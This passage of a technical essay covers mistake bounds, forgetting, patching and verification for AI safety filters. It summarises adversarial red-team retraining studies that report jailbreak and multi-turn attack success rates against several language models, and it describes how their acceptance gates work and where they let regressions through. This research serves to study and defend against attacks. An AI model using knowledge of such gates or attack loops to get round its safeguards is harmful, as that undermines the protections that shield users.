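Limiting the opponent doesn't help a learner that forgets earlier corrections. The termination proof for CEGIS assumes that every refuted hypothesis stays refuted, since otherwise the loop could keep returning to the same one. The halving bound also requires each correction to remove a fixed share of the remaining hypotheses. With 1,024 candidate rules, the limit is ten corrections if each removes half, 689 if each removes 1%, and 1,023 if each removes only the rule that failed.

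Neural network training doesn't work by removal. A gradient step replaces the parameters $w$ with

$$w - \eta\,\nabla \ell(w),$$

where $\ell$ is the error on the latest examples and $\eta$ is the step size. The result depends only on the current parameters and the latest examples. No setting of the network becomes unavailable, so a later step can restore an error that an earlier correction had removed.

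### Two weights and two corrections

Suppose the filter has only two detectors, one for code with weight $w_1$ and one for pathogens with weight $w_2$. It adds up the weights of the detectors that fire and blocks the request if the total is above zero. After each correction, training continues until the total on that request is $+1$ for "block" or $-1$ for "allow". If training reduces the squared error in small steps, the weights end up at the point nearest to their previous values where the total meets this target.

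The first correction is a request that sets off both detectors and should be blocked. The second is a request that sets off only the code detector and should go through.

| Correction just fitted | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Total on first request (should be positive) | Total on second request (should be negative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| second | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
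| first, replayed | −0.25 | 1.25 | 1 | −0.25 |
| second, replayed | −1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | −1 |

Fitting the second correction lowers the code weight so far that the filter allows the first request again. Weights of −1 and 2 satisfy both corrections exactly, so the corrections don't conflict. A learner that keeps a version space would not have moved to −1 and 0.5, because the first correction had ruled out every pair of weights that adds up to zero or less.

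Replaying the first correction once makes both decisions right. Each further round of replay halves the remaining error, and training on both requests together leads directly to −1 and 2.

If the staff store every correction and release only versions that fit them all, they never release a refuted hypothesis again, but the only general limit on the number of corrections is still $|H|-1$.

Replaying only a sample of the stored corrections gives a weaker result. Suppose each update repairs one failure and has a 0.1% chance of undoing each earlier correction. Once 1,000 corrections are in force, an update undoes one on average, so the total stops growing. If replay cuts the chance to 0.01%, the limit rises to 10,000. The staff could instead reject any update that undoes a stored correction. If the failures are independent and the chance is 0.1%, about 37% of updates would pass with 1,000 stored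 corrections, but only one in 22,000 would pass with 10,000.

### What the theory of gradient methods proves

A termination proof can measure progress towards the target instead of counting eliminated hypotheses. The perceptron also overwrites its weights, yet it has a mistake bound because the update after each mistake makes measurable progress.

For convex losses, a similar argument limits regret. Let $u$ be the best fixed weights, $D$ the largest distance between any two permitted settings, and $G$ the largest gradient. One step changes the squared distance to $u$ as follows:

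$$\|w_{t+1}-u\|^2 \le \|w_t-u\|^2 - 2\eta\,\bigl(\ell_t(w_t)-\ell_t(u)\bigr) + \eta^2G^2.$$

Whenever the learner does much worse than $u$ on a request, the step brings it closer to $u$. Adding this up over $T$ requests and choosing the best step size gives regret of at most $DG\sqrt{T}$. Zinkevich (2003) proved a bound of this form in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*. If $D$ and $G$ are both 1, the total excess loss over a million requests is at most 1,000.

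That bound covers the learner's error on each request only at the time the request arrives. A learner can have low regret and still get last month's requests wrong if it sees them again, so a developer who wants corrections to last needs a separate bound on *forgetting*, the error on earlier examples after later training.

Forgetting can be almost total even in a linear model where one set of weights fits every request. In a two-dimensional example, the gap between the current weights and the right ones is an arrow of length 1. Fitting a request removes the part of the arrow that lies along that request's inputs. If each request's inputs point 0.9° away from the previous one's, the arrow can turn with them and lose only about 0.01% of its length each time. In one such sequence, the error on the first request is 0.016 before training, zero right after its correction, and 0.988 after 100 further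 corrections.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How Catastrophic Can Catastrophic Forgetting Be in Linear Regression?*, found that repetition prevents this. They trained a linear model on $T$ tasks in a fixed cycle, fitting each one completely before the next. With $d$ parameters, and with inputs and weights scaled to length at most 1, the average squared error on the tasks after $k$ fits is at most

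$$T^2\min\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}},\,\frac{d}{k}\right).$$

With ten tasks and two parameters, 20,000 fits bring this below 1%. If the model has so many parameters that only the first term helps, it takes 100 million fits.

Training on tasks in random order also reduces forgetting. In *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025), Evron, Levinstein and colleagues proved that forgetting then falls at least as fast as $k^{-1/4}$, up to a constant, whatever the number of parameters. They proved a similar result for a single random pass without repeats. An opponent won't send requests in random order, but the staff can shuffle a stored backlog. All these theorems assume that the tasks are compatible and the model is linear, so they don't cover a language model.

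### Patches that fix only one input

The surest way to protect earlier corrections is to make each patch change the answer to only one prompt. The staff could keep a table of exact prompts with their right answers and check it before running the model. No later entry would undo an earlier one, but the table would need a separate entry for every bad prompt. If one in a trillion of the $10^{500}$ possible 100-token prompts fails, the table needs $10^{488}$ entries.

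In *The Alignment Flywheel*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) tested patches that cover a neighbourhood. They started with a learned function that scores points in a cube and gives high scores to many points it shouldn't. Each patch lowers the scores around one verified flaw. A planner chooses the patch's width, and shrinks or rejects any patch that would damage a protected region. On a grid of 8,000 cells, 4,927 were flawed and 783 were protected. After 12 rounds, no flawed cells remained and all the protected ones were intact. A version with a fixed patch width still hadn't finished after 25 rounds.

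This loop meets the first requirement because a patch can only lower a score, so a cleared cell stays cleared. If every round clears at least one cell, the loop ends within 4,927 rounds. It could still stall if the planner rejected every patch near a protected cell. The limit also depends on the grid, since halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by eight in three dimensions and by about eight million in 23 dimensions.

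Patches correct only a small area when scores are high. One patch in the paper is centred on a point with a score of 0.68 and has a width of 0.19. By the paper's formula, it cancels a score that high only within about 0.16 of its centre, or one to two grid cells.

Neighbourhoods are harder to define in text. In a second demonstration, an assistant drafts replies to patients, and a separate safety layer allows them, blocks them or refers them to a human. On 15 fixed cases, referrals fell from nine to six after the first batch of patches and to none after the second. One patch blocks every draft that contains "stop taking", so it would also block "do not stop taking your warfarin". "Discontinue your warfarin" would get through unless another patch caught it. The paper presents the demonstration as a test of the procedure, not of its medical adequacy.

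Patches can also remain in place even if the corrected behaviour does not last. In *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the same two authors patched a learned reward and then trained simulated robots on it. For robots walking through corridors, 972 patches reduced the share of rewarded states that were too close to a wall from 18.9% to 6.0%, and collisions fell from 1.90 to 0.27 per robot.

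The results were much weaker for a simulated four-legged "Ant" whose demonstrations often broke the new rules. Violations fell only from 88.4% to 80.2%, although the reward kept every patch, because the robot could still earn reward for moving forward while breaking the rules. Penalizing violations directly at every step reduced them to 1.9%, but that robot barely moved. Most of these runs covered only about half of the planned training. Malomgré and Simoens say that patching doesn't guarantee that the robot obeys the rules.

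### Repeated rounds of attack and retraining

Experiments on language models usually retrain the model itself. In each round, an attacker finds prompts that produce harmful answers, and the model is then trained to resist them. *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran three such rounds on two small models, with 600 attack targets and 1,000 harmless prompts per round. The attacker held conversations of up to five turns and was also retrained each round. The table gives the share of 200 harmful test requests on which the final attacker succeeded.

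| Version | Zephyr-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.5% | 50.5% |
| After round 1 | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| After round 2 | 30.5% | 27.5% |
| After round 3 | 23.5% | 24.0% |

Successive rounds removed 43%, 28% and 23% of the remaining failures for Zephyr, and 37%, 14% and 13% for Llama. If later rounds kept removing 23% and 13%, getting below a 1% success rate would take another 13 rounds for Zephyr and 24 for Llama. The method does not guarantee that these shares would stop falling.

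The evidence on needless refusals is unclear. The main results table shows Zephyr's score on XSTest, a test of wrong refusals where lower is better, falling from 0.283 to 0.231, but the text reports a 5.62% increase in the refusal rate. Every version in the main comparison was tested against the final attacker, so the comparison doesn't show whether the specific attacks corrected in round 1 worked again after round 3.

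*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automated more of the process. In each round, the system attacks the current model with three methods, tries several training recipes and keeps the best update that passes a gate. The final tests included X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack that was never used in training.

| Model | Accepted rounds | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | X-Teaming attacks that succeed | Harmless requests not fully answered |
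|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 11.1% → 0.5% | 80.5% → 17.0% | 4.0% → 1.2% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 2 | 85.2% → 2.6% | 100% → 27.7% | 4.0% → 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 35.2% → 0.7% | 98.7% → 37.7% | 3.6% → 1.6% |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 2.1% → 0.4% | 64.8% → 43.4% | 11.6% → 14.4% |

These improvements are large and took very few rounds, and needless refusals rose for only two of the four models. Zheng and colleagues report that every run stopped because no candidate in the next round passed the gate, though DeepSeek's run also reached the default maximum of three rounds. Unlike a query game that ends with a yes answer, these loops ended because a limited search found no acceptable update. X-Teaming still succeeded 17% to 43% of the time.

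The gate would end such a loop in any case, because it accepts an update only if the update reduces the number of successful attacks on a validation panel of at most 128 requests. If the panel and its recorded scores stay the same between rounds, the gate can accept at most 128 updates. This limit gives no information about prompts outside the panel.

The gate also does not require earlier corrections to keep working. If fewer than 5% of the panel's attacks succeed before training, the gate measures progress on 50 harder attacks and allows the success rate on the original panel to rise by up to two percentage points. Between steps 20 and 50 of one training stage for Qwen, successful attacks rose from 0 to 1 out of 128 on the original panel and from 2 to 4 out of 50 on the harder one. The system therefore kept the earlier version, although increases this small could easily be due to chance.

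Replayed safety examples made up 44% of Ministral's training data in its second round and 20% of DeepSeek's in its third, but the second-round recipes for Qwen and DeepSeek list none. Zheng and colleagues used a separate benchmark, HarmBench, to check existing defences. They don't report retesting the attacks that each earlier round had corrected, and they say that whether defences last over longer runs still needs to be examined.

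### Whether a failure directs the change

The proofs also assume that an update repairs the failure that prompted it. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, tested this on logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. The system picks a failed task at random, and a reasoning model reads the log and proposes a change. If the choice of task made no difference, the new agent would repair that task as often as it repaired its parent's other failures.

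Of 145 changes, 12 repaired the failure shown, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. In the main run, a typical change repaired about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. The best score still rose from 20% to 50%. The system chose later parents mostly from the better agents, and in a run without that selection, the best score in 80 attempts was 23%. In He's simulations, selection among changes with an average effect of zero produced a similar rise, though this doesn't rule out other causes.

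This result doesn't show that failure reports are useless, because the system asks for improvements that aren't specific to the task, and the agent that writes the code never sees the failure. The test also can't detect a change that repairs all failures equally, and the logs come from one system built on older models.

In a controlled experiment, a small model revised its own instructions after seeing a question it had failed and the correct answer. The revision fixed its answer to that question in 14 of 27 cases, compared with an expected 7.6. But on average, a revision fixed about 10 of 37 failures and broke about 44 of 143 correct answers. Many revisions rewrote a line that controlled the length and format of answers. In a second study, where the model couldn't edit that line, its revisions broke only 5% to 7% of correct answers, though the two studies also differed in other ways.

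Restricting a revision to one part of the instructions slightly reduced the damage for one model but increased it for another. For the second model, it helped to allow up to three attempts and keep the first that scored no lower than before on a separate set of questions. For complete rewrites, this reduced the share of correct answers broken from 14.0% to 9.6%.

He also ran loops of eight revisions. When the instructions contained a planted rule that spoiled many arithmetic answers, accuracy on unseen questions rose by 13 to 15 points because the loops removed the rule. Without a planted rule, the average gain was less than one point. This fits the theory's emphasis on shared causes. But every loop was set to stop after eight steps, so these runs can't show that revision would end by itself.

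The acceptance rule in these loops wouldn't guarantee that they end, either. It kept any revision whose score didn't drop on 180 questions, so a longer loop could alternate forever between two versions with equal scores. If scoring were exact, requiring the score to rise would limit the loop to 180 accepted revisions. But a revision could still fix two answers and break one that an earlier revision had fixed. A stricter rule would reject any revision that breaks a correct answer. At a breakage rate of 5% to 7%, an agent with 100 correct answers would lose five to seven of them in an average revision, so probably few revisions would pass.

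## Checking what the best learner would cost to run

Developers use gradient training because it is practical to run, although it lacks the guarantees of the halving algorithm and the Standard Optimal Algorithm. Those guarantees limit the number of mistakes but not the computing time. A developer also needs to know how few mistakes a learner can guarantee if it has to finish its calculations before it answers.

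For the filter, a direct version of halving evaluates all 1,024 lists on every request, which a computer can do easily. If each rule takes 100 bits to describe, there can be $2^{100}$ rules, or about $10^{30}$. The mistake bound rises only from 10 to 100, but a single prediction would take about 40,000 years at $10^{18}$ evaluations a second.

Some classes, though probably not all, have a shortcut that avoids tracking every candidate. With 100 detectors there are also $2^{100}$ lists, but a learner that starts with the full list and strikes detectors off makes at most 100 mistakes, and each correction takes at most 100 steps. Winnow and the perceptron also store only one weight per input.

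### A class that is easy in random order and hard in reverse

Blum (1994), in *Separating Distribution-Free and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain*, constructed a class that a fast learner can learn from random examples but that no fast learner can learn with few mistakes. His proof assumes that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of cryptography depends on them.

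Each rule in the class has a secret key, which generates a very long numbered series of requests and their right answers. Anyone who sees one request in the series can quickly work out all the later requests and answers, but not the earlier ones.

With random examples, the learner keeps the lowest-numbered request it has been told to block and computes everything after it, much as the filter learned a cut-off from random risk scores. By Blum's formula, 300 examples are enough for an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence, regardless of key length.

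An opponent who knows the key can send the series backwards. Earlier requests then don't help a fast learner predict the next one, so it errs about half the time. If 100-bit keys are long enough to be secure, it makes about 500,000 mistakes in a million requests. Halving would make at most 100 mistakes, but it would have to try $10^{30}$ keys for every prediction. Blum proved that the class stays hard even if the learner can choose requests and ask for the right answers to them.

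The class is artificial, so the result doesn't imply that any practical filter is hard to learn. But if one-way functions exist, no general method can turn every fast PAC learner into a fast learner that makes few mistakes.

### Computing the optimal prediction

On each request, the Standard Optimal Algorithm has to compare the Littlestone dimensions of two groups of rules. Suppose a developer has an arbitrary table of the answers that 1,024 rules give on 1,024 requests. A direct search for the deepest mistake tree tries every request at each level and follows both answers, so a search ten levels deep covers up to $2{,}048^{10}$ cases, or about $10^{33}$.

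Better methods probably can't avoid this kind of growth. According to *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* (Manurangsi and Rubinstein, 2017), Frances and Litman gave the first evidence in 1998 that no algorithm computes the Littlestone dimension in polynomial time (time limited by a fixed power of the table's size). The 2017 paper extends this to approximations within some constant factor. Its proof assumes that 3SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time even for programs that use randomness.

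Under a stronger assumption of the same kind, *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique* (Manurangsi, 2022) showed that a polynomial-time method can't do much better than answering "1" for every class. For 1,024 rules, that answer is wrong by a factor of up to ten. The table for a neural network would be too large to write out. If a circuit describes the class instead, computing the dimension is PSPACE-complete, and most researchers believe such problems are harder still.

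No fast learner can work out its own best mistake bound for every class, but Manurangsi and Rubinstein note that a fast learner might still play optimally without knowing the bound. Choosing the worst requests is also hard for the opponent, because a fast method for doing so would give a fast way to build the mistake tree. A real opponent may therefore force fewer mistakes than the Littlestone dimension allows. This doesn't help the learner with Blum's class, where the opponent needs only the key to send the requests in reverse order.

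### Retraining on all past failures

In a more realistic model, the learner can access the class only through a tool that returns *some* hypothesis that fits every correction so far. Assos, Attias and colleagues (2023) call this tool a *consistent oracle* in *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle*. Of the models in this section, this one is the closest to a developer who retrains on all past failures and gets a network that fits them.

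Assos and colleagues proved that such a learner can keep its mistakes below $C^L$ for a class of Littlestone dimension $L$. They don't specify the constant $C$, so their theorem gives no figure for dimension 10. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2023), in *Simple online learning with consistent oracle*, found a simpler method with an explicit limit. It makes fewer than

$$16 + 16^2 + \dots + 16^{2L}$$

mistakes, which is $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ for dimension 10. The Standard Optimal Algorithm would make at most ten.

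Some exponential growth in mistakes is unavoidable. Suppose an opponent contradicts the learner on 2,047 different requests in a row, and the oracle returns one new hypothesis after each. The learner has then seen at most 2,047 hypotheses, which is fewer than $2^{11}$, so their Littlestone dimension is at most ten and the opponent has broken no rule. Kozachinskiy and Steifer raised this lower bound to $3^L$ mistakes, or 59,049 when $L = 10$, by choosing the hypotheses more carefully.

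*Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2025) studies a learner with a stronger tool, which accepts any labelled set of requests, including ones the opponent never sent, and returns the hypothesis with the fewest errors on it. Even if the learner also uses randomness, the opponent can still force on the order of $2^L$ mistakes, or about a thousand when the dimension $L$ is 10, up to a constant factor.

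These figures don't apply to the filter, because any learner that fits the corrections makes at most 1,023 mistakes on 1,024 rules. They matter for very large classes with a small Littlestone dimension. Suppose a class has a billion rules, each blocking exactly one prompt. Its dimension is 1, so Kozachinskiy and Steifer's method makes fewer than 272 mistakes, while a developer who always deploys the oracle's latest hypothesis could make 999,999,999.

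The difference comes from voting. Kozachinskiy and Steifer's learner stores hypotheses the oracle returned earlier and predicts with the majority vote of a recent group. If a large group gets a request wrong, the learner keeps half the group, taken from the hypotheses that voted for the wrong answer. Every later hypothesis from the oracle gives the opposite answer on that request, so the kept and later hypotheses can form the two branches of a mistake tree. The class limits the depth of such a tree, which limits the number of mistakes.

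A developer who can deploy only one model at a time gets a weaker guarantee. Assos and colleagues' version for this case picks one stored hypothesis at random, and its mistake bound grows with the number of requests $T$. If the class contains at most ten rules that behave like a series of cut-offs on ten requests, the bound grows as $T^{22/23}$, or about 550,000 mistakes in a million requests, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

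In the theorems, the oracle may return the least helpful hypothesis that fits. Actual retraining tends to favour some solutions over others, and Kozachinskiy and Steifer think the number of mistakes may be much smaller in practice. But retraining may also fail to fit some corrections, and then even the exponential bound doesn't apply.

### When no rule is fully right

*The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) studies how much computation a learner needs for low regret if it can find the best rule for any set of past requests in a single step. It shows that for $N$ rules, the total number of steps must grow as $\sqrt N$, and gives a method that achieves this. The lower bound doesn't rely on unproven assumptions, but it applies only to learners that can't exploit structure in the class. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

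| Setting | Steps | For a class described by 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples, best rule found in one step | $\log N$ | 100 |
| Opponent, best rule found in one step | $\sqrt N$ | $10^{15}$ |
| Opponent, no such tool | $N$ | $10^{30}$ |

For a neural network, "one step" could mean a complete training run, so even $10^{15}$ steps would be out of reach.

Limiting the opponent lowers the cost. Haghtalab, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries*, studied smoothed opponents with a known base distribution, where a smaller $\sigma$ again means a freer opponent. Their learner finds one best-fitting rule per request. For a class of VC dimension $d$, its regret is at most about

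$$\sqrt{T\,d\,/\sqrt{\sigma}}.$$

With $d=10$ and $\sigma=0.01$, this bound is 10,000 over a million requests, again ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With $\sigma=10^{-6}$, it rises to 100,000, while a learner with unlimited computing time could keep its regret to about 12,000. Haghtalab and colleagues show that fast learners can't avoid a penalty of this kind. Once $\sigma$ falls below $10^{-10}$, the bound exceeds the number of requests, so it guarantees nothing against an attacker who chooses exact prompts.

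A learner that knows the requests in advance can also avoid the exponential number of mistakes. Attias and colleagues' learner first finds every pattern of answers that the class allows on those requests, by repeatedly checking whether some rule fits a given set of answers. For VC dimension 10 and 1,000 requests, this takes up to about $10^{33}$ checks. For cut-offs, a randomized learner that can call for a fitting rule needs only about $\log T$ such calls, even if it doesn't know the order of the scores.

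### The cost of a proof that no counterexample exists

A query game also needs a checker to examine every new version. The ten detectors can require eleven complete checks. If the candidate is a neural network, each check involves determining whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that this problem is NP-complete for networks of ReLU neurons, even with a single layer. A counterexample is easy to check, but every known algorithm that always determines whether one exists takes exponential time in the worst case.

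Checking a network is difficult because each neuron can be either on (passing on its weighted sum) or off. If a program fixes the state of every neuron, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But 100 neurons have $2^{100}$ combinations of states, about as many as there are rules in a class described by 100 bits. A method that tries every combination needs twice as much computing time for each added neuron.

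Practical tools avoid most of these combinations. If a neuron's weighted sum stays between 0.2 and 0.7 for all permitted inputs, the neuron is always on and the tool doesn't have to consider the off state. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) describes tools that divide the problem only where necessary, and others that compute a region guaranteed to contain every possible output. Like CEGAR's simplified models, such a region can prove the network safe but can also raise false alarms.

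A proof that assumes exact real arithmetic may not hold for a deployed network, which rounds its numbers. According to *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), verification is PSPACE-hard for networks with low-precision arithmetic when the specification refers to individual bits.

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, tests what neural network verification tools can do. Eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition again compared tools by scalability and speed (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

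Faster tools would not be enough to verify a chatbot, because they check constraints on a network's numerical inputs and outputs, and nobody knows how to write "the reply is harmless" in that form. Proving a narrow property of a small component is more realistic. For example, a developer might want to prove that a filter's risk score never falls when an extra detector fires. If the network reads only ten detectors, a program can try all 1,024 combinations, but 100 detectors have about $10^{30}$ combinations, so the developer needs a verifier.

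### When the search stops early

If the verifier runs out of time, it has found neither a counterexample nor a proof. A developer who treats this as a pass may accept a wrong candidate. If the developer treats it as a failure, the synthesizer gets no counterexample to learn from and may propose the same candidate again. The developer can ban that candidate, but this removes only one rule from the class, and that rule may be the right one.

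The counterexamples found before the time limit are still valid, so the bound on the number of corrections holds. How much reassurance an unsuccessful search gives depends on how long others will search. Suppose finding a certain failure takes 1,000 hours of computing on average, with the same chance of success in every hour. A developer who searches for 100 hours will miss it about 90% of the time, but attackers who spend 10,000 hours between them will almost certainly find it.

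An unfinished proof can be more useful than an unsuccessful search. Suppose a tool divides the permitted inputs into 1,024 regions and proves 1,000 of them safe before it stops. An opponent can then cause an error only in the other 24. To estimate how much ordinary traffic falls in those 24 regions, the developer can sample 3,000 random requests and check which region each belongs to, without judging whether the filter's answers are correct. If none falls in an unproven region, the filter's error rate on ordinary traffic is below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

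The developer can also send every request from the unproven regions to a human reviewer. This extends the protection against an attacker to all 1,024 regions, provided the reviewers judge correctly and can keep up even if the attacker sends only such requests.

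## Allowing for a target that moves and a model that is replaced

Even a complete proof covers only one version of the filter and one idea of what it should do. Developers revise their policies and new models replace old ones, and either change can restart the count of corrections.

Suppose the right list of detectors changes every month and the developer announces each change. The staff go back to the full list of ten detectors each time and make at most ten mistakes before the next change. That allows up to 120 mistakes a year, and an adversary can force all of them. Because the total can keep growing every year, the developer can only bound the rate of mistakes. With a million requests a year, that rate is at most 0.012%, but if the target changed after every hundred requests, it could be 10%.

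Starting over is wasteful if most of the old list is still right. In *Tracking the best disjunction*, Auer and Warmuth measure change by how many features enter or leave the rule, not by how often it changes. Suppose each announced change adds or removes exactly one detector. Every surviving list then has ten possible successors, so a change multiplies the number of candidates by at most ten. Halving needs $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ mistakes to undo that increase, and the limit on mistakes for the year falls from 120 to 46.

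### Changes that nobody announces

If nobody announces the changes, the staff can again restart halving whenever no list fits. Each run that ends in a restart includes at most 11 mistakes and at least one change. Twelve targets mean 11 changes, so there are at most 11 such runs, and the final run adds at most 10 mistakes. The limit is therefore $11 \times 11 + 10 = 131$ mistakes.

This works only if every correction is right and some list is fully right at each moment. Otherwise every exception looks like a change of target and can trigger another restart.

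Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, gave a method that copes with both problems. It keeps one weight per rule and competes with the best *schedule*, a division of the requests into segments with one rule for each. For $n$ rules, $\ell$ requests and $k$ switches, its extra loss compared with the best schedule is of order

$$k\log n + k\log(\ell/k).$$

The first term pays for finding the new rule after each switch, and the second for not knowing when the switches happen. Daga and Ramu point out that this bound is relative and asymptotic, so it doesn't give a number of mistakes by itself. A formula from Bousquet makes it possible to work one out. He derives the method from a prior in which the best rule changes with probability $\alpha$ after each request, and any other rule is equally likely to come next. A schedule with $k$ switches then has prior weight

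$$\frac1n\,(1-\alpha)^{\ell-k-1}\left(\frac{\alpha}{n-1}\right)^k.$$

If some schedule is right on every request, prior-weighted halving makes at most $\log_2(1/w)$ mistakes, where $w$ is that schedule's prior weight. For 1,024 lists, a million requests and 11 switches, with $\alpha$ set to match, the bound is 317 mistakes. Each switch adds about 28 to the bound, of which ten come from finding the new list and 18 from not knowing when the switch happens. Doubling the number of requests between switches adds only one mistake per switch.

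| Situation | Method | Mistakes per change | Limit for 12 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced, one detector changes | widen the set of surviving lists | 3.3 | 46 |
| Announced, any change | restart at each change | 10 | 120 |
| Unannounced | restart when no list fits | 11 | 131 |
| Unannounced | weighted vote over schedules | 28 | 317 |

The last method has the worst figure in the table, but it is the only one that tolerates errors well. After each request, it moves a share $\alpha$ of each rule's weight to the others, so a list that has been wrong for months can still regain weight after a switch. If the best schedule makes 10,000 mistakes, a randomized version with a well-chosen penalty makes at most about 12,300 on average. That bound would be 10,400 if a single list had been best all year.

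### Slow drift

Some targets move gradually, as when opinions shift about what counts as an insult. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, assume that requests arrive at random from a fixed distribution and that the right answer may change for at most a share $\Delta$ of traffic between one request and the next. Their learner looks only at a window of recent requests and their right answers, and uses the rule that disagrees with the fewest of those answers.

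The window must be long enough to learn from and short enough to stay current. To reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$ with a class of VC dimension $d$, the learner needs roughly $d/\varepsilon$ examples. Over that many requests the target may move by $\Delta d/\varepsilon$, which has to stay below about $\varepsilon$. The learner can therefore tolerate a drift of about $\varepsilon^2/d$ per request. Helmbold and Long's theorem gives a constant times

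$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{d\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

A developer can also use the result to work out how often they must sample. Helmbold and Long suggest this use for an assembly line whose machines slowly slip out of alignment. Suppose the right answer changes for 1% of the filter's traffic every day. With $d=10$ and leaving out the constant, holding the error rate at 1% takes about 4,600 labelled requests a day, and holding it at 0.5% takes about 21,000.

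More computing power wouldn't help much. Helmbold and Long prove that for linear rules with $n$ inputs, no learner can tolerate more drift than a constant times $\varepsilon^2/n$. They picture a water truck driving slowly down a dusty road, equally likely to be spraying or empty. An observer has to predict whether randomly chosen points on the road are wet. Points ahead of the truck are dry, but the observer can only guess about the first point behind it. With $n$ trucks on $n$ roads, the observer has to make $n$ such guesses. *Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment* (1998) extends the analysis to cases where the mix of requests also drifts, and comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible error.

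A sliding window handles rare, serious failures poorly. In the example it holds roughly 4,600 requests, or one day's worth, so a correction that the staff made to a dangerous request last week no longer has any effect. Developers would have to keep such corrections separately and remove them only if the policy behind them changes.

### A class that keeps growing

Sometimes the target is fixed but nobody knows how large a rule it needs. Suppose the developer can build new detectors without limit, and the target is a list drawn from the first $n$ of them, with $n$ unknown. There are $2^n$ such lists for each $n$.

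The prior-weighted version of halving still gives a bound. The staff give the class of lists for each $n$ a total weight of $1/(n(n+1))$, which adds up to 1 over all $n$, and split it equally among the $2^n$ lists. A target that needs the first $n$ detectors has a weight of at least $2^{-n}/(n(n+1))$, so

$$M \le n + \log_2\bigl(n(n+1)\bigr).$$

The limit is 16 mistakes for ten detectors, 113 for a hundred and 1,019 for a thousand. Not knowing in advance that ten detectors are enough raises the limit by only six. But an opponent can force $n$ mistakes with $n$ detectors, so no single limit holds for every target.

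The same weights improve the guarantee for a cut-off on a whole-number score with no upper limit. Allowing everything until the first mistake gave no bound on mistakes, even for a known cut-off. If each cut-off $c$ has a weight of $1/(c(c+1))$, a weighted vote makes at most 19 mistakes when the correct cut-off is 1,000, whatever scores arrive.

Lu (2023), in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, showed that a class allows a separate finite mistake bound for each target exactly when it is the union of a numbered series of classes, each with finite Littlestone dimension. Lu's learner runs a copy of the Standard Optimal Algorithm for each class in the series and follows the copy with the lowest sum of mistakes so far and position in the series. If the target is in class $k$, which has dimension $d_k$, the sum for that class's copy never exceeds $d_k + k$. The learner therefore follows at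 most $d_k+k$ copies and makes at most $(d_k+k)^2$ mistakes. For the filter with ten detectors, this bound is 400. Weighted majority over the same copies, with the weights above, lowers the bound to 40.

### Finite, but for how long?

Lu's opponent has to fix the target before the first request, while the opponent in *A Theory of Universal Learning* may leave the target undecided as long as some rule fits all its answers so far. With an unlimited supply of detectors, the second opponent can send a request that sets off only detector 1, then one that sets off only detector 2, and so on, and contradict the filter every time. Some finite list of detectors fits the answers at every stage, so the opponent is allowed to do this, and the mistakes never stop. In patching, the per-target bound holds if the developer settles the policy at the start, but not if reviewers decide each case as it arrives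 and can always add another detector.

The whole-number cut-offs keep the number of mistakes finite on every run, even against this freer opponent, because they have no infinitely deep mistake tree. The same is true for a chatbot with infinitely many tools, where tool number $k$ can receive $k$ kinds of request and the target blocks some kinds of request to just one tool. The learner allows everything until its first mistake, which reveals which tool has blocked requests. If that tool is number 50, at most 49 mistakes remain. Before the first mistake, though, nobody can give a limit on the total.

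The proof that covers all such classes uses *ordinals*, which extend the whole numbers past infinity, to measure progress. In the tool example, the count starts at the first infinite ordinal. The first mistake lowers it to some finite number, and each later mistake lowers it further. An ordinal can decrease only finitely many times, but how many times depends on the finite number left after the first mistake.

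Developers can't tell from either guarantee whether the process has finished. After 16 mistakes, the staff with the growing list know that no more will come if the target needs at most ten detectors, but they don't know whether it does. Random requests don't remove the difficulty, because the time of the last mistake is then a random quantity whose spread the theory doesn't control, as *A Theory of Universal Learning* notes. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) uses the fact that some finite number of random examples is enough to reach zero error with a given probability, but that number depends on the unknown distribution. It can even be impossible to find out which guarantee applies. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) proves that learnability is undecidable in general, both with and without a uniform bound.

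A developer can get a usable mistake bound by committing to a maximum number of detectors. If the written policy allows at most 50, the bound for striking off detectors is 50, and a 51st mistake proves that the limit was too low or a correction was wrong. Without that limit, the developer has to rely on a fresh random test of the finished version, which covers only typical inputs.

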